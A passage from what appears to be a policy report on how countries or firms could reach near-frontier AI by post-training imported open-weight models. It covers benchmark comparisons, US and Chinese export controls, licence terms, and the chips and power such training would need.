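S is 1 if the rollout succeeded and 0 if it failed, C is its cost, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. If λ is 0.1 per dollar, a successful rollout gets a reward of 0.9 if it cost $1 and 0.6 if it cost $4, so training favours the cheaper success. Customers can choose how much effort the model puts into a task. Cognition used a different λ for each effort level but trained all the levels in one run, whereas Moonshot had trained separate experts for each subject and effort level and merged them by distillation. Cognition also tripled its number of RL environments and used early versions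 of SWE-2 to make the checks on its tasks stricter.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares the result with K3 and with GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest public models at the time:

| Test | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 (100 hardest tasks) | 44.2% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
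| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 57.9% |

On the first three tests, SWE-2 was within about 3 points of GPT-6 Astra or ahead of it. The third, Terminal-Bench 2.1, had become so easy that it no longer separated good models from the best ones. On Terminal-Bench 4, a much harder version, SWE-2 scored less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra. Someone who saw only the first three rows would conclude that Cognition had caught up.

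The RL added between 4.5 and 5.8 points on every test. That closed nearly two-thirds of K3's gap to GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode, but only about a sixth of the gap on Terminal-Bench 4. Most of SWE-2's ability came from K3, which alone reached 88% of SWE-2's score on FrontierCode and 79% on Terminal-Bench 4. Cognition notes that K3 had already had extensive RL for coding agents. The table therefore understates what RL can add to a base model, since it shows only what a second developer's RL added on top of the first's. For the same reason, a haven could import much of the benefit of RL along with the weights.

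Cognition probably didn't run the Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests of K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol itself, because its figures are identical to those Moonshot published in July. Moonshot tested K3 in its own harness and used the best available published scores for rival models.

The same post includes Grok 4.6, a SpaceXAI model that Cursor presents as joint work. SpaceXAI trains its own models on one of the world's largest clusters, but SWE-2 beat Grok 4.6 on all four tests, by 2 points on FrontierCode and 7 on Terminal-Bench 4. Large training runs evidently don't guarantee a better coding model than a developer can make by starting from someone else's.

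In October, Cognition replaced FrontierCode 1.1 with a harder version. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the model solutions change 89% more lines of code, and the criteria demand more thorough work. The new test separated models that had looked almost equal:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
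| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

Between the two versions of Cognition's test, SWE-2's deficit against GPT-6 Astra grew from 3 points to 19, and it fell behind Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cognition designed both versions and had no obvious reason to make its own model look bad. Google's and SpaceXAI's models also lost 19 to 21 points, so a large drop is not peculiar to models built on another developer's model. This weakens the inference that such models do well on familiar tests and poorly on new ones.

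### SWE-2.1 and the models of November 2026

Cognition's next model showed that SWE-2 had been well short of what RL could get out of K3. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), published on 24 November, says that SWE-2.1 again came from "pure reinforcement learning on Kimi K3", with no continued pretraining. The comparison includes Kimi K3.1, Moonshot's own successor to K3, and recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic:

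| Test | SWE-2 | SWE-2.1 | Kimi K3.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 24.1 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 47.3 | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 24.2 | 50.0 | 59.7 | 65.8 | 61.5 | 65.2 |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 63.7 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 77.4 | 61.3 | 71.8 |
| ProgramBench | 17.0 | 44.0 | 31.5 | 65.0 | 66.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE Marathon 1.2 | 32.5 | 54.9 | 38.8 | 73.1 | 68.8 | 58.1 |

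SWE-2.1 roughly doubled SWE-2's score on Terminal-Bench in eleven weeks. K3 had scored 5.8 points below SWE-2 on an earlier version of the test. If the gap is about the same on version 4.1, K3 would score around 18, and Cognition's RL would account for about 32 of SWE-2.1's 50 points. RL accounted for about a fifth of SWE-2's score. Most of SWE-2's ability therefore came from K3, but that is probably no longer true of SWE-2.1 on this test.

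The new model also beat Moonshot's own update, K3.1, on four of the five tests, by as much as 21 points on FrontierCode. K3.1 led by about 10 points on Terminal-Bench. An importer can therefore get better performance from a model than its original developer does, at least in the importer's own speciality.

The FrontierCode result calls for some caution because Cognition released both the benchmark and the model, publishing FrontierCode 2.0 four weeks before SWE-2.1. Even if it kept the test tasks out of training, it knew the grading criteria better than anyone and could have created training tasks in the same style. However, the model also improved greatly on Terminal-Bench, ProgramBench and SWE Marathon. Cognition attributes much of the gain to training for general intelligence and long tasks rather than narrower coding skills.

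SWE-2.1 scored within 5 points of Gemini 4 Neon on every test except Terminal-Bench. But it trailed the best score in the table by about 6 points on FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas QA, 16 on Terminal-Bench, 18 on SWE Marathon and 22 on ProgramBench. The table has no scores for OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable models, the companies' strongest public lines, although Cognition had included both when it launched SWE-2. On Terminal-Bench 4 in September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap to the frontier may therefore be larger than the table suggests.

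### A national project, an open project and a training service

Cursor and Cognition are both American companies with easy access to chips and engineers, so their success is weaker evidence of what a small country could do. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that most states can realistically control how they run and deploy AI but can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They cite estimates that the cost of leading models multiplies by two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the relevant computing power. They recommend open-weight models as one of several protections against losing access to American systems. Heavy post-training of an imported model falls between running a model and training one from scratch.

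The United Arab Emirates, which had pretrained smaller models but none at the frontier, tried this middle course in September 2025. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, and the technology company G42 used supervised fine-tuning and RL to turn Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, into K2 Think (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2). Its developers said it matched much larger models, especially in mathematics. A group at ETH Zurich disputed this, partly because some of the test problems had appeared in the training data. K2 Think shows that a state-backed team outside the leading countries can carry out the whole process, but not that it can reach the frontier.

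Prime Intellect, the American company behind INTELLECT-2, did something similar with INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025. It started from a Z.ai base model with 106 billion parameters, applied supervised fine-tuning and RL, and published both the weights and its training software. Kimi K3 has more than 25 times as many parameters, so neither project provides much evidence of how hard it would be to train a current model.

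A newcomer might not have to build the training systems for a model of that size. In August 2026, Applied Compute, another American company, adapted its software for full fine-tuning of K3 and offered this to customers as a service. Feng and Bertoncini describe the heavy demands K3 places on training, communication and storage in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (2026), and say the company tested its system by training a coding agent.

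### How broad is the ability?

A frontier-level model has to be good at much more than coding. The main table in Cognition's SWE-2 announcement gives scores only for coding tests, and Cursor's product page lists only coding tests for Composer 2.5. The best available guide to these models' other abilities is therefore the model each was built from, assuming RL on code left those abilities intact.

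Kimi K3 was a strong start in this respect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) compares it with the leading American models of July 2026 in many fields. This selection covers science questions (GPQA Diamond), very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam), questions about images (MMMU-Pro), web research (BrowseComp) and professional work (GDPval-AA):

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
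|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| MMMU-Pro | 81.6 | 81.2 | 83.0 |
| BrowseComp | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (rating) | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 |

K3 is about level with both rivals on science questions and questions about images, and slightly ahead on web research. It is 10 points behind Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam and 92 rating points behind it on GDPval-AA, which tests professional work. If that rating works like chess ratings, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Artificial Analysis produced the GDPval-AA ratings, while Moonshot ran or collected the other results. Some requests that Fable 5 refused may have gone to an older Claude model, which could have lowered Fable 5's scores a little.

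Moonshot says that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users will notice the difference. Artificial Analysis independently ranked K3 fourth of 580 models on its general index, with a score of 57.1, compared with 59.9 for Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. A developer that started from K3 would have been less than 3 points behind the leader before doing any training of its own. But the comparison dates from July, and the leading American developers have since released newer models.

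It is less certain that an importer's RL preserves this breadth. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, RL on mathematics brought little benefit in other fields. Cognition reports that training SWE-2.1 improved its performance in a variety of other fields, but the detailed evidence concerns cybersecurity, which is closely related to coding. So far, importers have come close to the frontier on some coding tests, but there is no comparable evidence that they have done so more broadly.

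### Kimi K3's cyber scores before and after an importer's training

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 on cybersecurity, where it was clearly behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026, used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

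| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Most severe result on ExploitBench | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | Not stated | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |

The assessment was preliminary, and the testers' estimate of K3's overall cyber ability was less certain than their estimates for other models because it relied on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary users can't do. Still, K3 was well behind the leaders in cyberattacks, a much larger gap than on the general tests from the same month, where it was nearly level with them on science questions.

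Four months later, Cognition reported that SWE-2.1 scored 80% on ExploitBench. The two scores may not be comparable, since Cognition and the government testers could have used different harnesses, numbers of attempts or token limits. But a single tester ran both SWE models on another test, ExploitGym, where SWE-2 scored 12.1% and SWE-2.1 scored 27.3%, compared with 20.7% for Kimi K3.1 and 34.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. Both SWE models started from the same K3 weights, so the difference between them came from Cognition's training. A government's test of an open-weight model can therefore go out of date within months, because another company can train the model to do much better at what the government tested.

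## Where would a haven get its starting model, and could the supply be cut off?

Cognition could train Kimi K3 because Moonshot had put the weights online. A developer in a haven could download them too, or it could make a deal with the owner of a closed model or pretrain its own. No government can easily take back a file already on a haven's machines. But the United States and China, where most of the strongest models come from, can influence whether havens get better ones, and both have moved towards controlling exports of AI models.

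### Which open models are available?

Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July 2026. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Seven companies were running the model for customers by that date.

K3 was a few months behind the closed frontier when it came out, though the exact lag depends on the model used for comparison. It matched or beat GPT-5.5, which was on the market by May, on most of the tests Moonshot AI published. It trailed Claude Fable 5, released in June, by a modest margin overall. But Fable 5 is a version of Anthropic's Mythos with added safeguards, and a few dozen selected organisations had been able to use Mythos since April.

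The gap was wider on some difficult tests. K3 scored 23.4% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, compared with 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 scored 58.3% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate desktop software, compared with 66.1% for Fable 5.

Moonshot does not appear to have released K3's base model. Its model card describes only a post-trained version, which always reasons before it answers. When the American company Magic compared the latest open base models in September, it used Kimi K2 as Moonshot's entry. A post-trained model can be an advantage for a developer that plans only to do more RL, because it already has the benefits of Moonshot's RL. Continued pretraining is riskier because training on ordinary text can undo some of the post-training. Moonshot also stores K3's weights at about four bits each to make the model cheaper to run, so an importer starts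 from rounded values.

DeepSeek does publish its base models, including V4-Pro's, but V4 probably trails the frontier by more than K3 does. In Magic's tests, V4-Pro's base model predicted text only slightly better than Kimi K2, which is a year older and much smaller than K3. A developer in a haven must therefore choose between a stronger model that someone else has already post-trained and a weaker base model that it can post-train from the start.

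Some alternatives come from outside China. Nvidia's open base model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, predicted text about as well as V4-Pro in Magic's tests. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon also has an open-weight model, Ergo. A haven that lost access to Chinese models could therefore start from one of these, though it would probably be weaker than K3.

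### What do the licences forbid?

Moonshot's licence terms have become stricter. According to Willison, the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 mainly required products to display the model's name if they had more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

Under the K3 licence, if a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business takes in more than $20 million together with its affiliates over any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3, or anything derived from it, commercially. The limit covers all the group's revenue, so a large company can't avoid it by setting up a small subsidiary.

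That limit is low for anyone trying to reach the frontier. A developer that sold access to its model to recover the cost of a run of 10^26 operations (about $70 million, by Heim and Koessler's estimate) would soon need Moonshot's consent, and Moonshot could refuse or charge a high price. The condition would not affect a government that used the model only for its own work.

The terms can also depend on how a developer gets the model. Databricks, an American data company, offers Kimi models on its service but forbids customers from using the models or their output to train a competing model. A developer that wants to train Kimi further would therefore do better to download the weights than to rent access on these terms.

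A licence matters only where courts will enforce it. A haven's courts might not, but a developer that broke Moonshot's terms could still face claims in the countries where it sold its products. The licence would therefore constrain a haven that wants to export AI services.

### Getting access to a closed model

The owner of a closed model could license it by giving a developer in the haven a copy of the weights under contract, but would then have to trust the developer not to copy or leak the owner's most valuable asset. Keeping the weights on machines the owner controls is safer, even if those machines are in the haven. The developer supplies tasks and data, the owner's software runs the training, and the developer uses the trained model through an interface. Large-scale RL could then take place in the haven without any local company holding the weights.

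A US rule from January 2025, which never took full effect, illustrates how such hosting might work. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required approved data centres to store controlled weights on dedicated devices and limit how much data could leave through each interface. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the data centre could offer access only through a narrow interface, for example for fine-tuning. Extracting a file the size of K3 in six months would take a rate of about 100 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

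Stolen weights would work as well as licensed ones, but the thief would get no updates or support and would risk sanctions and lawsuits.

### The US rule of January 2025

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put the weights of advanced models under US export control for the first time with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The framework covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, counting both pretraining and all later training. The law firm Perkins Coie estimated in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) that this threshold was roughly twice the number of operations used to train the most advanced models at the time.

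Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could have received controlled weights without a licence if they met the security conditions. Companies based anywhere else, including Argentina and the United Arab Emirates, would have needed a licence, which the bureau would normally have refused. However, an American company could have stored its own weights in a data centre in either country, so the rule favoured hosting under the owner's control.

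Published weights were exempt, whatever their size. The bureau also excluded closed models trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the strongest open model using the best published methods. The threshold could therefore rise as open models improved. The exclusion makes sense because there is little point in restricting a closed model when an equally good one is freely available.

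The bureau also anticipated a developer that starts from an open model, trains it heavily and keeps the result closed. Such a model stayed exempt unless its further training exceeded the higher of two amounts:

limit = max(2.5 × 10^25 operations, 25% of total training operations)

The rule covered only models trained with at least 10^26 operations in total, so a quarter of a covered model's training was at least 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Perkins Coie reads the percentage as referring to all the training the model has had. On that reading, the 25% limit was always the one that applied, and a closed model kept its exemption if at least three-quarters of its training compute came from the published model.

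Cursor's approach would have failed that test, since its own training made up 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5. Composer 2.5 would still not have been subject to US controls, because its total of about 4 × 10^25 operations was below the threshold. A model built the same way from K3 would have been, unless the exclusion for models no better than the best open one applied. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, 3.25 times as many as Kimi K2.5, so training it further on as many tokens as Cursor used for Composer 2.5 would take about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. That alone exceeds the threshold, and it would very probably be more than a quarter of the total compute.

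The rule could also have applied to such a model in a haven. It covered weights that a foreign company had produced on advanced chips subject to US controls, and the text in AGORA's database includes models modified by post-training. The developer could have trained and used its model at home but would have needed US permission to send a copy abroad.

The bureau also addressed training on another model's output. If more than 10% of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data. If the other model's weights were closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. So a haven's developer could have exceeded the threshold by relying heavily on answers from a large American model.

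None of this took practical effect, because the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. Woodward and Rogoyski call this a rescission, while the law firm Mayer Brown describes it as a policy of non-enforcement. Either way, the 2018 export-control statute behind the rule remained in force.

### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

A year later, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used that statute to send Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos or Fable models, including foreign customers anywhere and its own foreign employees in the United States. Officials had reportedly heard of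 a way around the models' safeguards that allowed people to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The department relied on a provision of the 2018 statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports that might end up with foreign military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers both uses novel. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners everywhere. The letter also controlled access to a running model, whereas the 2025 rule had controlled weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using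 software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

Foreign businesses lost the models without warning. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, some companies had to stop mid-task, and the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight.

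On 26 June the department allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored international access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. HSF Kramer attributes the outcome to Anthropic's cooperation with the government, not to a court ruling, so the episode didn't settle whether the department had the power it claimed.

The controls lasted less than three weeks, but they would alarm anyone planning to build a national AI industry on a hosted American model. A developer that had paid to train such a model further would have lost access to both its version and the original, because both would have been on the model owner's machines. An open-weight model it had already downloaded would have kept working.

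The government has also begun to review models before release. An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary process that can last up to 30 days. HSF Kramer doubts that it is entirely voluntary, because the controls on Anthropic followed so quickly. The administration reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations first, and OpenAI did so. So even without a ban, a developer abroad could get the best American models later than its American rivals.

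### China's draft controls

China matters more for the haven strategy because Chinese companies supply the strongest open models. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, Chinese officials began closed-door talks in June 2026 about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, open and closed. The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

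The Ministry of Commerce published a milder draft on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a model containing restricted technology abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces.

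The draft bans a few exports outright. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from Chinese state media, lists among the banned exports the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and the core technology of agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. A general-purpose model such as K3 doesn't obviously fall into either group.

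Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, which protects anyone using the published weights of K3 or V4. The exemption may not cover a future model, because its technology is not public until the developer releases it. The ministry promises simplified licensing for open-source exports, which implies that some releases would need a licence. If so, Beijing could delay or refuse a particular release without banning open models in general.

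Public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November, and companies have had to register some technology transfers since the day of publication. The ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export. It also has a reason to keep allowing model exports, since Chinese developers have won customers abroad with low prices and improving quality. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing's interests could change, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese targets.

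A haven that relies on free weights also needs other companies to keep finding it worthwhile to release them, and a company can stop without any government order. American companies such as Meta led the way in open-weight models, but by September 2026 Magic was treating Meta's newer model, Muse Spark, as having no openly available base.

### What would a cut-off do?

The effect of a cut-off depends on who holds the weights:

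| Source of the model | What the haven would lose | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded open weights | Later releases | The current model and everything trained from it |
| Licensed copy of closed weights | Updates, and probably the legal right to use the model | The file, unless the owner can disable it |
| Closed model hosted by its owner | The model and the haven's trained version of it | Its tasks, data and saved outputs |
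| Model pretrained at home | Nothing directly | The model and the ability to make another |

A cutoff would hurt a haven with downloaded weights gradually. Its model would work as well as before, but rivals would start from better ones. Moonshot AI's releases suggest how fast the gap could grow. The company says K3 uses training compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, which appeared a year earlier. K3 also takes 3.25 times as much compute per token. If Moonshot pretrained both on the same number of tokens, K3 had the equivalent of about eight times K2's compute, and a haven that had lost access after K2 would have fallen that far behind in a year.

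Further RL can probably make up only part of such a difference, as the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues and Cognition's switch to K3 both suggest.

Continued pretraining could keep an old model's knowledge up to date. A haven could also train the model on answers from newer models, which China's draft would still let foreigners collect through an interface. But terms like Databricks's forbid using answers to train competing models, and providers can block customers they suspect of doing so. An old model would probably also learn less from the answers than a better base model would.

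A complete cut-off would be hard to organise because three countries would have to act. The United States would have to restrict open models from companies such as Nvidia and Amazon, which it chose not to do in 2025, China would have to restrict its own, and France would have to stop Mistral from releasing its models. Restrictions by a single country would do a haven less harm, and the most harmful of these would currently be the loss of the Chinese models.

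Woodward and Rogoyski compare controls on open models with the US restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s. Those restrictions failed because encryption methods spread through papers and free software, and the government had lifted most of them by 2000. The comparison fits models that are already public but fits future models less well, because each new model requires someone to pay for another large training run, whereas a good encryption method remains useful for decades.

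### Could a haven pretrain its own model?

Woodward and Rogoyski also draw a parallel with satellite navigation. The United States controlled GPS and could deny it to others in a crisis, so Europe and China built their own systems and Russia revived an older one. Fear of losing access to AI models could likewise encourage countries to pretrain at home, if they can afford it.

Magic, which is building models for coding and AI research, says in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek's V4-Pro base model with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for about $0.5 million. V4-Pro took roughly 10^25 operations to pretrain, so Magic's model needed about 2 × 10^23, somewhat less than GPT-3. Magic then trained a model with ten times more compute, for about $4 million, and estimates that producing one as good with DeepSeek's methods would cost more than $100 million.

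The comparison measures how well the models predict text that they haven't seen:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

A lower number is better. At 0.2 bits per byte, the model's predictions would let a program compress a 1,000-byte piece of code to about 200 bits, or 25 bytes. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. Magic used private code from Magic and other companies, recent research papers, and step-by-step solutions to private mathematics problems.

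| Text | V4-Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Magic's larger model | Magic's compute advantage over V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.194 | 48 times |
| Research papers | 0.404 | 0.421 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 45 times |
| Mathematical solutions | 0.678 | 0.695 | 0.619 | 0.587 | 127 times |

Magic removed test documents that overlapped with its training data, and the hosting company Fireworks checked the results for the rival models. But Magic chose the texts and ran the comparison itself. It also gave less priority to subjects such as local news and facts about notable people, so a model trained this way could be weaker in areas that matter for general use.

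The estimated compute advantage is also sensitive to small errors in the scores. On private code, Magic's largest model used ten times the compute of its second largest but scored only 0.008 bits per byte better. At that rate, an error of 0.002 bits per byte in a rival model's score would change the estimated advantage by a factor of nearly two. The estimate also depends on which rival is used. On mathematics, the advantage was 15 times against Nemotron 3 Ultra, rather than 127 times.

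Other developers have become more efficient too. Magic calculated that its training was 31 to 58 times as efficient as Kimi K2's on the three kinds of text. If Kimi K3's training was 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, Magic's advantage over K3 would be about 12 to 23 times. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their base models, so Magic could not test whether they already have methods as good as its own.

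In experiments by Shen and colleagues, models that predicted text better also tended to be more useful after post-training, though good text prediction does not guarantee this.

If these savings hold up and spread, access to imported models will matter much less. A haven that could pretrain a good base model for a few million dollars would not need permission from Moonshot or Beijing, and a ban on exporting weights would not stop it. It would still need the method, and Magic attributes its gain to tens of changes in the model's design, the training procedure and the data, so an outsider could not simply copy one idea. Hiring people who know the method might work better than importing a model.

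Cheap pretraining would not by itself bring a haven to the frontier, because the leading laboratories could use similar methods with far more compute. The haven would also still have to pay for RL. The base model that Magic says it can train for $0.5 million would take less than 1% of the compute that Cursor used for its own training of Composer 2.5.

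## What chips, power, tasks and people would the post-training need?

A haven that imports a base model, or pretrains one using little compute, still needs a data centre for the RL. The training that Cursor added to Kimi K2.5 to make Composer 2 took roughly 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which one fairly small data centre could supply. Matching the RL of a leading laboratory could take one of the largest data centres in the world. Either way, the developer would also need a large supply of tasks, reliable graders and experienced staff.

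### From FLOP to megawatts

The number of chips depends on how fast each one works and how long the run lasts:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds)

A chip that performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second would do about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP in a 90-day run (about 7.8 million seconds). At that rate, Cursor's part of Composer 2 would need about 4,600 chips. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other overheads, they would draw about 9 megawatts (MW).

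The power figure is about right for Nvidia's GB200 chips. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) estimates that 200 MW of cooling is enough for about 110,000 of them, or 1.8 kW each. Newer chips need more power. *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Saudi company Humain plans to add 84 MW for about 27,000 chips, which is 3.1 kW each. But newer chips are also faster, so a run needs fewer of them.

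The assumed speed is more doubtful. A GB200 can perform at most about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 5 × 10^14 is 20% of its peak, the top of the 5–20% range that Epoch AI assumed for RL. That speed is still plausible for Cursor, because part of its compute went into continued pretraining, which keeps chips busier than RL does. Cursor also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, which the chips process at least twice as fast as 16-bit.

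| Share of 16-bit peak | Cursor's part of Composer 2 | 10 times larger | 50 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18,500 chips, 37 MW | 185,000 chips, 370 MW | 926,000 chips, 1,850 MW |
| 10% | 9,300 chips, 19 MW | 93,000 chips, 185 MW | 463,000 chips, 926 MW |
| 20% | 4,600 chips, 9 MW | 46,000 chips, 93 MW | 231,000 chips, 463 MW |
| 40% | 2,300 chips, 5 MW | 23,000 chips, 46 MW | 116,000 chips, 231 MW |

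A developer with fewer chips can train for longer. At 20% of peak, the smallest run takes about 10 million chip-hours whether it lasts three months or six. At a hypothetical rent of $3 per chip-hour, the smallest run would cost $30 million and the largest $1.5 billion.

These figures cover only the final run. In the Olmo 3 project, experiments and failed attempts took more than 90% of the chip-hours spent on RL. A developer that experimented as much would need about ten times the compute of its final run in total, so the middle column also roughly estimates the compute for a whole programme whose final run is the size of Cursor's.

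The compute needed also depends on the starting model. Training Kimi K3 on as many further tokens as Cursor used for Composer 2.5 would take about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. At 20% of peak throughput, that would require about 28,000 chips and 57 MW for 90 days.

### Which sites are large enough?

xAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, had about 230,000 chips and drew about 300 MW in September 2025, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Its successor, Colossus 2, was the largest AI data centre in operation a year later, when Epoch AI estimated its computing equipment at 946 MW. The run 50 times larger than Cursor's would occupy about half of Colossus 2 for three months at 20% of peak, and nearly all of it at 10%.

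Such sites can go up quickly if power is available. xAI bought the Colossus 2 warehouse in March 2025 and had about 200 MW of cooling there by late August. After opposition to gas turbines in Tennessee, it bought a former power plant just across the state border in Mississippi, where regulators let it run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. So xAI has already crossed a state border for lighter rules, though those rules covered power plants, not AI.

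The Gulf states are building on a similar scale. The Emirati company G42 is leading a plan to build 5 gigawatts of AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with American partners. The first phase is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. Its first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 200 megawatts is enough for 100,000 chips, more than 20 times as many as Cursor's part of Composer 2 would need and about twice as many as the tenfold run would.

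Humain's 84 MW expansion in Saudi Arabia would hold nearly six times as many chips as the Composer 2 run needs. But The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 MW of the expansion is for an unnamed American customer. A local developer can't assume it will have access to chips in its own country.

Stargate UAE costs about $30 million per megawatt. At that price, a 9 MW site would cost about $280 million and a 463 MW site about $14 billion. The $3 billion data centre that a Polish company has proposed in Argentina would have about 100 MW if its budget includes the chips, which is just enough for the tenfold run.

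Power and security could limit the Gulf's plans. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the UAE project, at full capacity, could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Reuters' sources said the UAE would now probably spread the later phases across several sites, though G42 said work was going as planned. A network of smaller sites would suit RL better than it would suit a large pretraining run.

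### Matching a leading laboratory

Many governments and large companies could afford Cursor's run, but it focused on coding. Lambert said in November 2026 that complete post-training at the frontier was rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes, much as pretraining was in early 2023. He thinks a lot of funding and commitment could solve the problem. He has worked on open post-training projects since 2023, so he knows the difficulty firsthand, but he also has an interest in more funding for such work.

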